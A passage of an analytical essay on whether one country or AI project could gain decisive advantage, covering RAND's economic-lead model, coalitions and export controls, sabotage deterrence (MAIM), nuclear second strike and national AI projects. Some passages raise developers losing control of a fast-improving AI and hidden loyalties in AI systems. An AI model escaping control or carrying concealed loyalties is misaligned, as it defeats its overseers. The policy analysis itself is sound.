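A country that produced 90% of the world's goods might still be unable to give orders to other countries. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. The United States cannot dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the country destroy its rivals' ability to strike back. That would be a military route to winning, whereas he had set out to describe a peaceful one.

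An economic lead might also be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop and others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking control of resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, the leader's share would stay the same. A country with 60% of world output could get 90% of the solar system only if being first gave it a large advantage, and he leaves open whether it would.

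### RAND's model of a widening lead

In Davidson's equation, a country pulls ahead because it is large. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a contest that a leader can win because its technology is better. A *decisive economic advantage* arises when economic feedback widens an early AI lead until followers can no longer challenge it.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware available to run it. When investment is slow, it also tracks the gap in other capital. Apart from a temporary head start for the leader, the main gaps change as follows:

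- Change in the technology gap = *λ*ₓ × technology gap + *β* × gap in actual use
- Change in the use gap = *ρ* × technology gap + *λ*_z × use gap, minus a penalty when hardware is short
- Change in the hardware gap = *μ* × income gap + *λ*ₕ × hardware gap

The three *λ* terms show how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The other terms show how one gap affects another. Using AI more widely yields experience that improves it (*β*), better AI is used more widely (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

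A lead can then become self-reinforcing in three ways. If *λ*ₓ is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. If it is negative, the lead can still grow through use and experience, provided that hardware is plentiful and

*βρ* > *λ*ₓ*λ*_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, copying closes both the technology gap and the use gap at about 20% a year, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. That makes the left side 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows.

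The third way is reinvestment. Scarce hardware at first holds the leader back, because it can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But if the leader spends its higher income on more hardware and the follower can't afford to keep up, the shortage eventually protects the leader. With fast investment, this happens if *βμ* > *λ*ₓ(*λ*ₕ + *μ*).

#### Four cases and 4,000 simulations

Sytsma combined fast or slow investment with plentiful or scarce hardware, which gives four cases. With fast investment and plentiful hardware, only technology and use determine whether the lead grows. With slow investment and plentiful hardware, the effect on income is delayed but the outcome is the same. With fast investment and scarce hardware, the outcome depends on whether reinvestment relieves the shortage. With slow investment and scarce hardware, all the delays interact and no simple condition determines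 the outcome. Hardware can become scarce or plentiful during a contest.

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its outside advantages faded. He focused on runs in which the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio in 20 years from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

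| Head start | Investment | Lead eventually closes | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
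| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the lead closes, but it makes an extreme gap more likely. In the middle column's runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years, a much smaller gap than the word "decisive" implies.

These percentages are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew *λ*ₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start, and in this model every such run diverges. The upper end is based on estimates of how much automation would speed up software progress, and on two rough assumptions about how much of that would matter and how much of the advantage would last.

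Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Nearly four fifths of the runs that assumed an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about one in eighteen. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion only 20% likely would therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about a fifth of cases, rather than the half that Sytsma found.

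Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of those 82 runs, and wider use alone for two. The condition for growth through use isn't hard to meet. With *β* and *ρ* at the middle of their ranges, their product is 0.25, more than twice the largest opposing value from copying. But as the leader used more AI, it nearly always ran short of hardware, and reinvestment then became the main cause of the growing gap. On these results, a state that doesn't have an intelligence explosion needs the money and industrial capacity to keep building, which again favours large states.

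#### Why it helps to act early

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do. He reran the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, changing the conditions from the moment the leader's income first passed five times the follower's. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. *Ecosystem containment* keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, so it is used less and gains less experience. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years.

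| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

With an intelligence explosion, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted earlier, when the gap was smaller. Acting earlier helps because a feedback loop widens a gap in proportion to its size, so the same policy has less to undo. A shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although some runs with an explosion took only three years.

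Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial may matter more than its strength. His results support this less clearly without an intelligence explosion, because strong denial works almost as well at a fivefold gap as it does earlier. The poor results against an explosion depend partly on how much he assumed a policy could do. Even strong denial lowers *λ*ₓ by only 0.06, so it can't end an explosion unless *λ*ₓ was already below 0.06. A policy that could shut down the leader's data centres would do far better, but the model doesn't include one.

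#### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a bloc never runs short of people for tasks that AI can't do. He shows in an appendix that a decisive advantage is still possible without this assumption, but that the lead may widen at a different speed. While people still do much of the work, using more AI adds less to output.

He also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. If followers copied faster as they fell further behind, which is roughly what Japan and China did, many of the gaps that grow without limit in the model would settle at a large but finite size. The model also has no trade in goods or services between the blocs, so it includes the sales that Davidson expects to spread technology only as part of a general rate of copying.

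The model's most important omission for Christiano's premise is population size. It measures income per person, so a 100-fold gap means 100 times the output only if the two blocs have equal populations. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If its average income were 100 times that of everyone else, it would produce about four fifths of the world's output. Israel, with roughly one in 800 of the world's people, would produce about a ninth with the same income advantage. A small state could therefore have a decisive economic advantage over each of its rivals, in Sytsma's sense, and still be far below Davidson's threshold of one half.

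With only two blocs, the followers can't combine against the leader, and nobody can change sides. Yet full-stack denial would usually require countries to act together. China could not cut the United States off from advanced chips alone, and the United States can restrict China's supply only as long as other chip-making countries cooperate.

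## Whether coalitions form, hold together and can stop a leader

Many people expect that when one AI project pulls ahead, its rivals will join forces. People who cited Christiano in 2019 relied on this expectation. They thought that if a leader kept its discoveries to itself, everyone else could share theirs with each other but not with the leader.

Kokotajlo doubted that a coalition could keep anything from the leader. A coalition large enough to do more research than the leader would include many organisations, and somebody in one of them would leak or sell its secrets, giving the leader the coalition's discoveries as well as its own. Suppose each organisation that knows a secret has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year. A secret that only the leader knows has a 95% chance of lasting the year, compared with about 21% for a secret that thirty coalition members know. To keep its discoveries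 from the leader, the coalition would need something close to a worldwide embargo, and Kokotajlo asked why states with that much power wouldn't simply annex the leader or shut it down.

He also thought the coalition would be hard to form. Together, the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one, but they seldom try. He expected some AI projects to form alliances, resulting in two or three blocs of almost equal strength.

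Christiano didn't see why spying should favour the leader. A company that cuts itself off from trade is harder to spy on, but he thought this protection was rarely worth the lost business. He also thought nobody has to found a coalition, because trade already lets participants use one another's technology.

Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether spying would matter more or less if progress were faster. Christiano thought it would matter less if spying didn't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo thought each successful theft would be worth more, because the thief would gain more progress from it.

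In 2026 ideas flow both ways between Chinese and American companies, through what the Chinese companies publish and what the American companies sell. A leader that stopped selling could still read its rivals' publications, so the asymmetry Kokotajlo describes is most plausible for a secret project that a government pays for, which would not need revenue from sales.

The asymmetry also applies much more to ideas than to things. A spy can copy the plans of a chip-making machine in minutes, but the leader must still build the machine, and only ASML has managed to build the most advanced kind. A coalition that controls such machines doesn't need to keep its research secret. Controlling them also answers Kokotajlo's question about annexation, because the Dutch government can keep ASML's best machines out of China without any power to shut down a Chinese company.

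### Whether states unite against the strongest

In political science, a state *balances* when it allies with others against the most powerful or threatening state, and *bandwagons* when it allies with that state. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance because no world government protects them, and a state that helps the strongest one win will be at its mercy afterwards.

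In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found that states allied against a strong or threatening state far more often than they sided with it, but they responded mostly to threats rather than to power alone. A state posed a more serious threat if it was nearby, had offensive weapons and seemed to have aggressive intentions. Weak states with no useful allies were more likely to join the stronger side.

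States can be very slow to unite against a leader. European states fought revolutionary France and then Napoleon in a series of coalitions from 1792 to 1815. Prussia stayed out in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, then fought him without Austria in 1806 and lost. Prussia and Austria both sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812. It took until 1813 for Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria to all fight him at the same time, and they captured Paris the following spring.

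Coalitions against a leading state can also fail. In ancient China, the rivals of the state of Qin formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with bribes, threats and separate peace agreements. It conquered the last six rival states between 230 and 221 BC. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues, includes this case in a study of international systems over more than two thousand years. It concludes that a single dominant state was about as common as a balance of power. Threatened states often hoped that others would do the fighting, or recognised the danger too late.

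Jack Levy and William Thompson found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) that, over five centuries, European powers often formed coalitions against the state with the strongest army on the continent. They rarely did so against the strongest naval and trading power, and more often allied with it. Such a power wanted markets more than its neighbours' territory, and it had much to offer its partners.

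An AI leader that sells its services abroad looks more like the naval power. The United States has been in this position since the Cold War ended, and most rich countries are its allies. If AI began to make conquest easy for the United States, the country would look more like Napoleon's France, and by Walt's reasoning other states would have more reason to unite against it. But they might have only months to do what took Napoleon's enemies twenty years. They would also have to know about the threat, and they would have less to react to if the project were secret.

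### Why members might refuse the first step

Davidson describes another obstacle in the Forethought essay. By his growth argument, any group with more than half of world output can outgrow everyone else by trading among its own members. If 100 people each control 1% of the world economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25.

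If nothing stops this, a bloc of 14 follows, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Someone who joins the original 51 without knowing who will be dropped later has a 4% chance of being among the last two. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody takes the first step.

Foresight can also stop the splitting earlier. Two equal partners are safe from each other, since neither has more than half. In a group of three, any two can exclude the third. In a group of four, three would have to combine to exclude the fourth, but one of those three would be the next victim and should refuse. A group of four is therefore safe, and by the same reasoning so are groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64. So 64 of the 100 could exclude the other 36 and stop there, if all are exactly equal and reason perfectly.

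Real countries are very unequal, which makes the problem worse for America's allies. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its main allies produce 50.5% of world output, and the United States alone produces 25%. It would need only one other member, even Australia, to have a majority within the bloc. Together they could leave the Europeans and the Japanese behind, and the United States could then do the same to Australia. A European government that foresaw this might not want to help exclude China, since China would be its most important alternative partner.

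Davidson gives four reasons why a bloc might form anyway. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, although a successful coup makes the next one more likely. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could later use as grounds for excluding the rest. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. Or the bloc might be one country, whose government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

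He finds the replies about ideology and government power most convincing. The reply about government power works, but it is a reason to expect a single state to win rather than a coalition. Ideology has looked less reliable since June 2026, when the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, officials didn't seriously consider the effect on American allies, who lost access too. A shared belief in democracy did not protect the allies' access, even though nobody intended to exclude fellow democracies.

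Nobody has yet built AI that can bind a government to its promises, but states have older ways to make leaving a coalition expensive, such as putting their money and factories where they can't take them back.

### The leader's own coalition

The United States, the leader in AI, has formed the field's largest coalition so far. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on equipment. In December 2025 it also started Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI whose first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. The declaration covers minerals, chips, energy and data centres, but it doesn't oblige its members to refuse a sale.

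These arrangements fit Levy and Thompson's pattern. Countries that own some of the most important parts of the chip supply chain have joined the strongest AI power, and the arrangements slow down the country in second place.

The closest precedent is CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It lasted because its members had a common enemy and most of them depended on American protection. Members still broke its rules when a sale was attractive enough. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls that, according to American officials, helped it make quieter submarine propellers. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Even Margaret Thatcher's government told British companies to honour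 their contracts, and Reagan gave up after five months.

Today the United States, which leads the coalition, is also tempted to sell. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was far better than the chips China had been allowed to buy, though it was not Nvidia's best. Leicht mentions a strategic argument for such sales, that China will work harder on its own chips if it can't buy American ones, but he thinks the main reason for them is that Nvidia wants the money. Allies whose companies have given up Chinese customers at Washington's request may wonder why they should keep doing so.

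The same countries could in principle use their position against the United States, which also depends on their machines, factories and memory chips. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and each would have to trust the others not to accept a separate deal.

### A joint project of middle powers

Followers could also pool their resources and build frontier AI themselves. Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, used to be sceptical of this. After the shutdown of Fable 5, he estimated that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years, though he warns that some of his figures may be far off.

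| Item | Cost over four years | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres |
| Political support | $80 billion | Lower energy bills, payments to host regions and dividends for people who lose out |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,000 people, many of them from American AI companies |
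| Acquisitions | $25 billion | Roughly half of the existing AI companies in the member countries |
| Temporary compute | $25 billion | Rented chips and government supercomputers |
| Power | $13 billion | Electricity, grid improvements and new generating capacity |
| Foreign AI | $3 billion | Coding agents for the first 18 months |

Leicht thinks a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia could agree quickly. They produce about 18.5% of world output, so $125 billion a year would cost them a little under 0.6% of their combined output. That is between the shares of American output spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but he doubts they would join reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees. With those three, the coalition's combined economy would be about as large as America's.

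The project would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could forbid the sale, which is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Leicht proposes what he calls a coercion shield, in which the members threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that American chip companies need. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the project. He admits this is highly risky, since the members would use up their best bargaining position on a project that might fail.

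The United States could also make a separate offer to one member, such as new data centres or an exemption from export rules. Leicht therefore wants the members to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Each would own part of the company, and a country that left early would lose what it had put in. This is a simpler form of the binding promise that Davidson hoped AI might provide.

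Leaks help a follower. Leicht wants to hire from American laboratories partly because researchers bring what they know with them, which he calls a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He expects such hiring to become less useful as laboratories divide up their secrets and AI systems do more of the work.

Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. The three million Blackwell chips he budgets for may be too few by then. They equal very roughly 7 million H100s, and OpenAI would pass that in the spring of 2027 if it kept tripling its compute every year. Leicht expects the American companies to keep adding chips, but thinks the project can manage with less compute because it would have few customers to serve at first.

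*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, is more hopeful. It compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training, and each can then run the model as much as it needs under its own control. The article counts 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, so a project might attract these researchers but could not count on all of them.

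According to the article, the United States had nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, China 15% and Europe 5%. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would have perhaps a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan. The article suggests that clever design can make up for part of the difference, as DeepSeek and Mistral have shown. Leicht replies that the low costs reported for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not experiments or the AI agents that help with research. He would rather have no project than a cheap one, because a country doesn't need a slightly worse model of its own if it can buy American ones, and needs the best if it can't.

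The usual examples of successful cooperation are the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Airbus caught up with Boeing, the American leader, but it took from 1970 until 2003 to deliver more aircraft in a year. Airbus could buy American engines throughout, and Boeing couldn't use its aircraft to design better ones, as a leading AI project could use its models.

Even if everything went well, Leicht's project would only catch up with the leaders. Its budget for chips and data centres, about $70 billion a year, is roughly 7% of what the world spent on AI capital in 2026. As a third serious contestant, the project would make it harder for the United States or China to win outright, but it would have little chance of winning itself. Leicht doesn't expect governments to attempt it. He offers the plan partly to show how much they would have to give up, and says sceptics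 can read it as proof that it would never work.

### Stopping a leader by sabotage

A weaker state may not need to match the leader if it can damage what the leader is building. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, base a plan on this idea. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

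Their argument starts with a country whose rival is about to have the only superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Either way, the country is better off disabling the project first. It could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. If all the great powers understand this, none should dare to try for a monopoly.

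Sabotage avoids most of the difficulties of a coalition. One country can do it without partners, without keeping a large alliance's secrets and without accounting for half of world output. Free-riding is still a problem, because every country would prefer that another carried out the attack and suffered the retaliation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff like this may arise by default. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The cyberattacks destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq put far more effort into a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Sabotage mostly delays a project, which might be enough in AI, since a year's delay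 is longer than most of the leads that Epoch AI has measured. But an attack on a data centre destroys chips and leaves the knowledge intact, and a company can keep copies of its models elsewhere.

#### Whether rivals would know when to act

A country can use the threat of attack to deter a rival's AI project only if it can tell how far the rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that it can. Satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, even though they had followed Chinese AI for years. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and provoke an attack by mistake, or it might find a new method that nobody notices until too late. Spies who could see enough to judge a rival's progress could also steal its technology, so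 the rival has a strong reason to keep them out.

Michael Mazarr of RAND raises more basic objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is also no clear point at which an attack would be justified. A country that believed it could reach superintelligence before it was attacked would have a reason to hurry, because it could then prevent the attack.

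He thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. The nuclear peace lasted because each side knew it could retaliate after being attacked, so neither had to strike first. Under MAIM, each side would have to be ready to strike first at all times, on the basis of ambiguous intelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the plan against its critics. In their account, the great powers would be inclined to sabotage a threatening project even if no one had proposed MAIM, and the right stabilising measures could turn that inclination into deterrence. This is a fair answer to people who think MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the measures would work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence because it would slow down both sides, but warns that projects may become hard to sabotage by quieter means. That would leave only the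 threat of missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

A RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that the risk of preventive attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to have it will stay ahead. A government that believes an AI project could win outright would therefore be the most likely to attack a rival.

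Mazarr thinks leaders needn't believe this. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment decides the contest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

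Mazarr's plan is clearly safer than MAIM if progress is as gradual as he expects, but it has a serious weakness if AI research accelerates sharply within a year or two. He wants the United States to disperse and protect its data centres so that nobody can gain by attacking them. The same measures would protect a project that was about to win outright, and its rivals would lose their easiest way to stop it.

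### Nuclear weapons against an AI leader

Countries with nuclear weapons can also resist without stopping the project. Winter-Levy had raised this point with Davidson, and explained it at length in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even an enormous lead in AI won't let one country dictate to another that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

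The leader could remove the other country's ability to retaliate by destroying all of its nuclear weapons at once, cutting the communications between its leaders and its forces, or building missile defences that stop whatever survives.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay under water for months, radar hardly penetrates the sea, and the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles and is full of noise. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to pick out faint signals, but the other country could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every one of the submarines.

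AI should be better at finding missile launchers that travel by road, since the United States already has more satellite images than its analysts can examine. Here too, cheap measures such as nets over roads, dummy vehicles and faster trucks help the defender.

Almost certain success against each weapon isn't enough for the attacker. Suppose a country has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, it succeeds about 90% of the time and suffers nuclear retaliation the other 10%. The chances wouldn't be independent, because a single detection method might find every launcher, or a single trick might hide them all. But the attacker couldn't find out which beforehand, because it can't rehearse a first strike on the real target.

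Submarines have been harder to hide than this suggests. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War, and made real progress against mobile missiles too. Kokotajlo also has in mind a much larger lead than anyone had then. In the discussion under the Forethought essay, he estimates it at 50 years of military technology. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods nobody can foresee, but answers that armed forces take a long time to test and adopt new technology, especially if a mistake could start a nuclear war.

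Lalwani and Winter-Levy think an attack on communications is the most plausible danger. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from better targeting, but the networks that connect it to the missiles may be vulnerable.

If they are right, a leader could not achieve the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition while its main rivals kept their nuclear forces. It could still become far richer than those rivals and win most disputes with them, because a nuclear threat is believable only when a country's survival or something close to it is at stake. Nuclear weapons also directly protect only the nine countries that have them. Germany, Japan and most other members of a possible coalition have none and rely on promises from the United States, which may be the leader they want protection from.

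A secure deterrent also weakens the case for sabotage. A Chinese government that trusts its submarines has less reason to attack an American data centre, since it could survive an American lead. It has the most reason to attack if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail.

Winter-Levy thinks such periods could occur if AI improves faster than the threatened country can adapt. Rivals would notice if the leader filled the ocean with sensors or built huge missile defences, and would have time to respond, but they might not notice if it only got much better at interpreting the images and signals it already collects. A government that suspected this could put its missiles on higher alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them, and might then have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

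## What follows for safety and for control of the project

A government that fears losing the AI contest can try to win, sabotage its rivals, rely on its nuclear weapons, or agree with its rivals that nobody will try to win. A state has more reason than a company to take risks, because it might lose its independence and not just customers. But a state can also sign a treaty, admit foreign inspectors and order its companies to stop.

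### The case for a national push

In 2024, Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a push. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it complete dominance, and he wanted democracies to have it first. He also thought a healthy lead would help with safety. A country that was well ahead could give up part of its lead by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to make sure it could control its AI. It could then negotiate worldwide safety rules from a position of strength.

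In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz splits the case for a push into four claims:

- AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good if the United States were the one to get it.
- The United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying to build it is the best choice even after rivals react.

People who favour a race usually argue for the last claim and assume the other three. But someone could accept those three and still reject the last, because China might respond with a similar project or an attack.

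Mateusz also asks what would happen if the United States raced but could not gain a decisive advantage. The United States and China might end up in a standoff like the nuclear one, with more dangerous weapons than before. Even a much stronger United States would have to bargain with China, and people who favour a race rarely explain how it would use a lead that was not decisive.

### Why the same beliefs make a race dangerous

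In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of the case for racing for the sake of argument. The first is that the first state with superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that, if both premises hold, a race is extremely dangerous in three ways.

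The first danger is war. If China believes that an American project will put it at America's mercy, it has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard with a project this large. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security could stop China from keeping up through spying, but that would give it more reason to attack.

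The second danger is losing control of the AI. To overwhelm every army and every other AI system, the winning AI would have to improve extremely fast, because rivals could match gradual progress. The developers would then have very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. The third danger is that the few people in command of an AI that could defeat any foreign army could probably also use it against their own country's institutions.

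The argument about control depends on the advantage arriving suddenly. Davidson and Sytsma describe leads that could widen over years. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because the losing side would see that it was going to lose and the technology would spread. If they are wrong, the leader would have more time to make its AI safe, but its rivals would also have more time to stop it.

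#### How much trust it takes to hold back

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with made-up values for each outcome. Others think a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
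| Value to a country that holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Value to a country that races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, their own table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, but their explanation fits only the version above.)

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

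10*p* > 1 + *p*

so the country only needs to be about 11% confident in its rival. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

The result is sensitive to the values, however. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Confidence a country needs to hold back |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 8 | 33% |
| Holding back alone is worth −20 | 72% |
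| Racing alone is worth 12 | No level is enough |

The third row is a problem for Katzke and Futerman. On their own premises, a state that holds back while its rival wins is at the rival's mercy, so the more decisive a victory would be, the more a country loses by trusting the wrong rival. The last row describes a government that expects to win, control its AI and remain a democracy. Whether states can avoid a race therefore depends largely on how good a victory would be for the winner, and the three dangers are reasons to think it wouldn't be very good.

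Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance that China builds it below 10%.

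#### Whether China is racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a race has started. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. If they are right, an American push to reach superintelligence first could start a race.

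Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead is also open to question. He assumed that China wouldn't start a war to prevent an American victory, and that Washington would then make safety a priority, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. The lead may also be too short to be much use. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so the United States could pause for at most about that long before China caught up, and probably for less if research sped up.

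Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

### One national project or several

A government that pushes also has to decide whether to merge its companies' projects. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

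A merger would end the competition that tempts Western companies to neglect safety. The gain might be small, because teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has safety benefits, because companies look for flaws in one another's systems, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

Every additional project also adds another chance of a fatal mistake. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of building an AI it can't control, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A single project would be safer on this count unless the lack of competitors made it so careless that it was more than four times as likely to lose control.

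The effect on China is harder to predict. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American chips would bring the growth of AI training forward by about a year, which could give the United States more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, which its government could do with fewer legal obstacles, or even by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson add that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

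A merged project would have fewer computer systems to protect and could use the government's best security, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to do more to keep AI models away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

They worry most that a single Western project would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct or find a hidden loyalty in the AI. The project could also keep its best systems for itself, since it wouldn't have to sell them to stay in business. And the president could oversee one project much more closely than five, so the project and the government would be less independent of each other.

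Rules could reduce these risks. The government might let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project from buying media companies or lobbying politicians. But a powerful project could stop following these rules, whereas a private company has to serve customers to survive. Hadshar and Davidson find the overall effect of a merger very unclear, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad".

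Events since then offer some support for both sides. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's demands because it was a separate company, but since there were other companies, its refusal wasn't a veto.

### Who directs a coalition's AI

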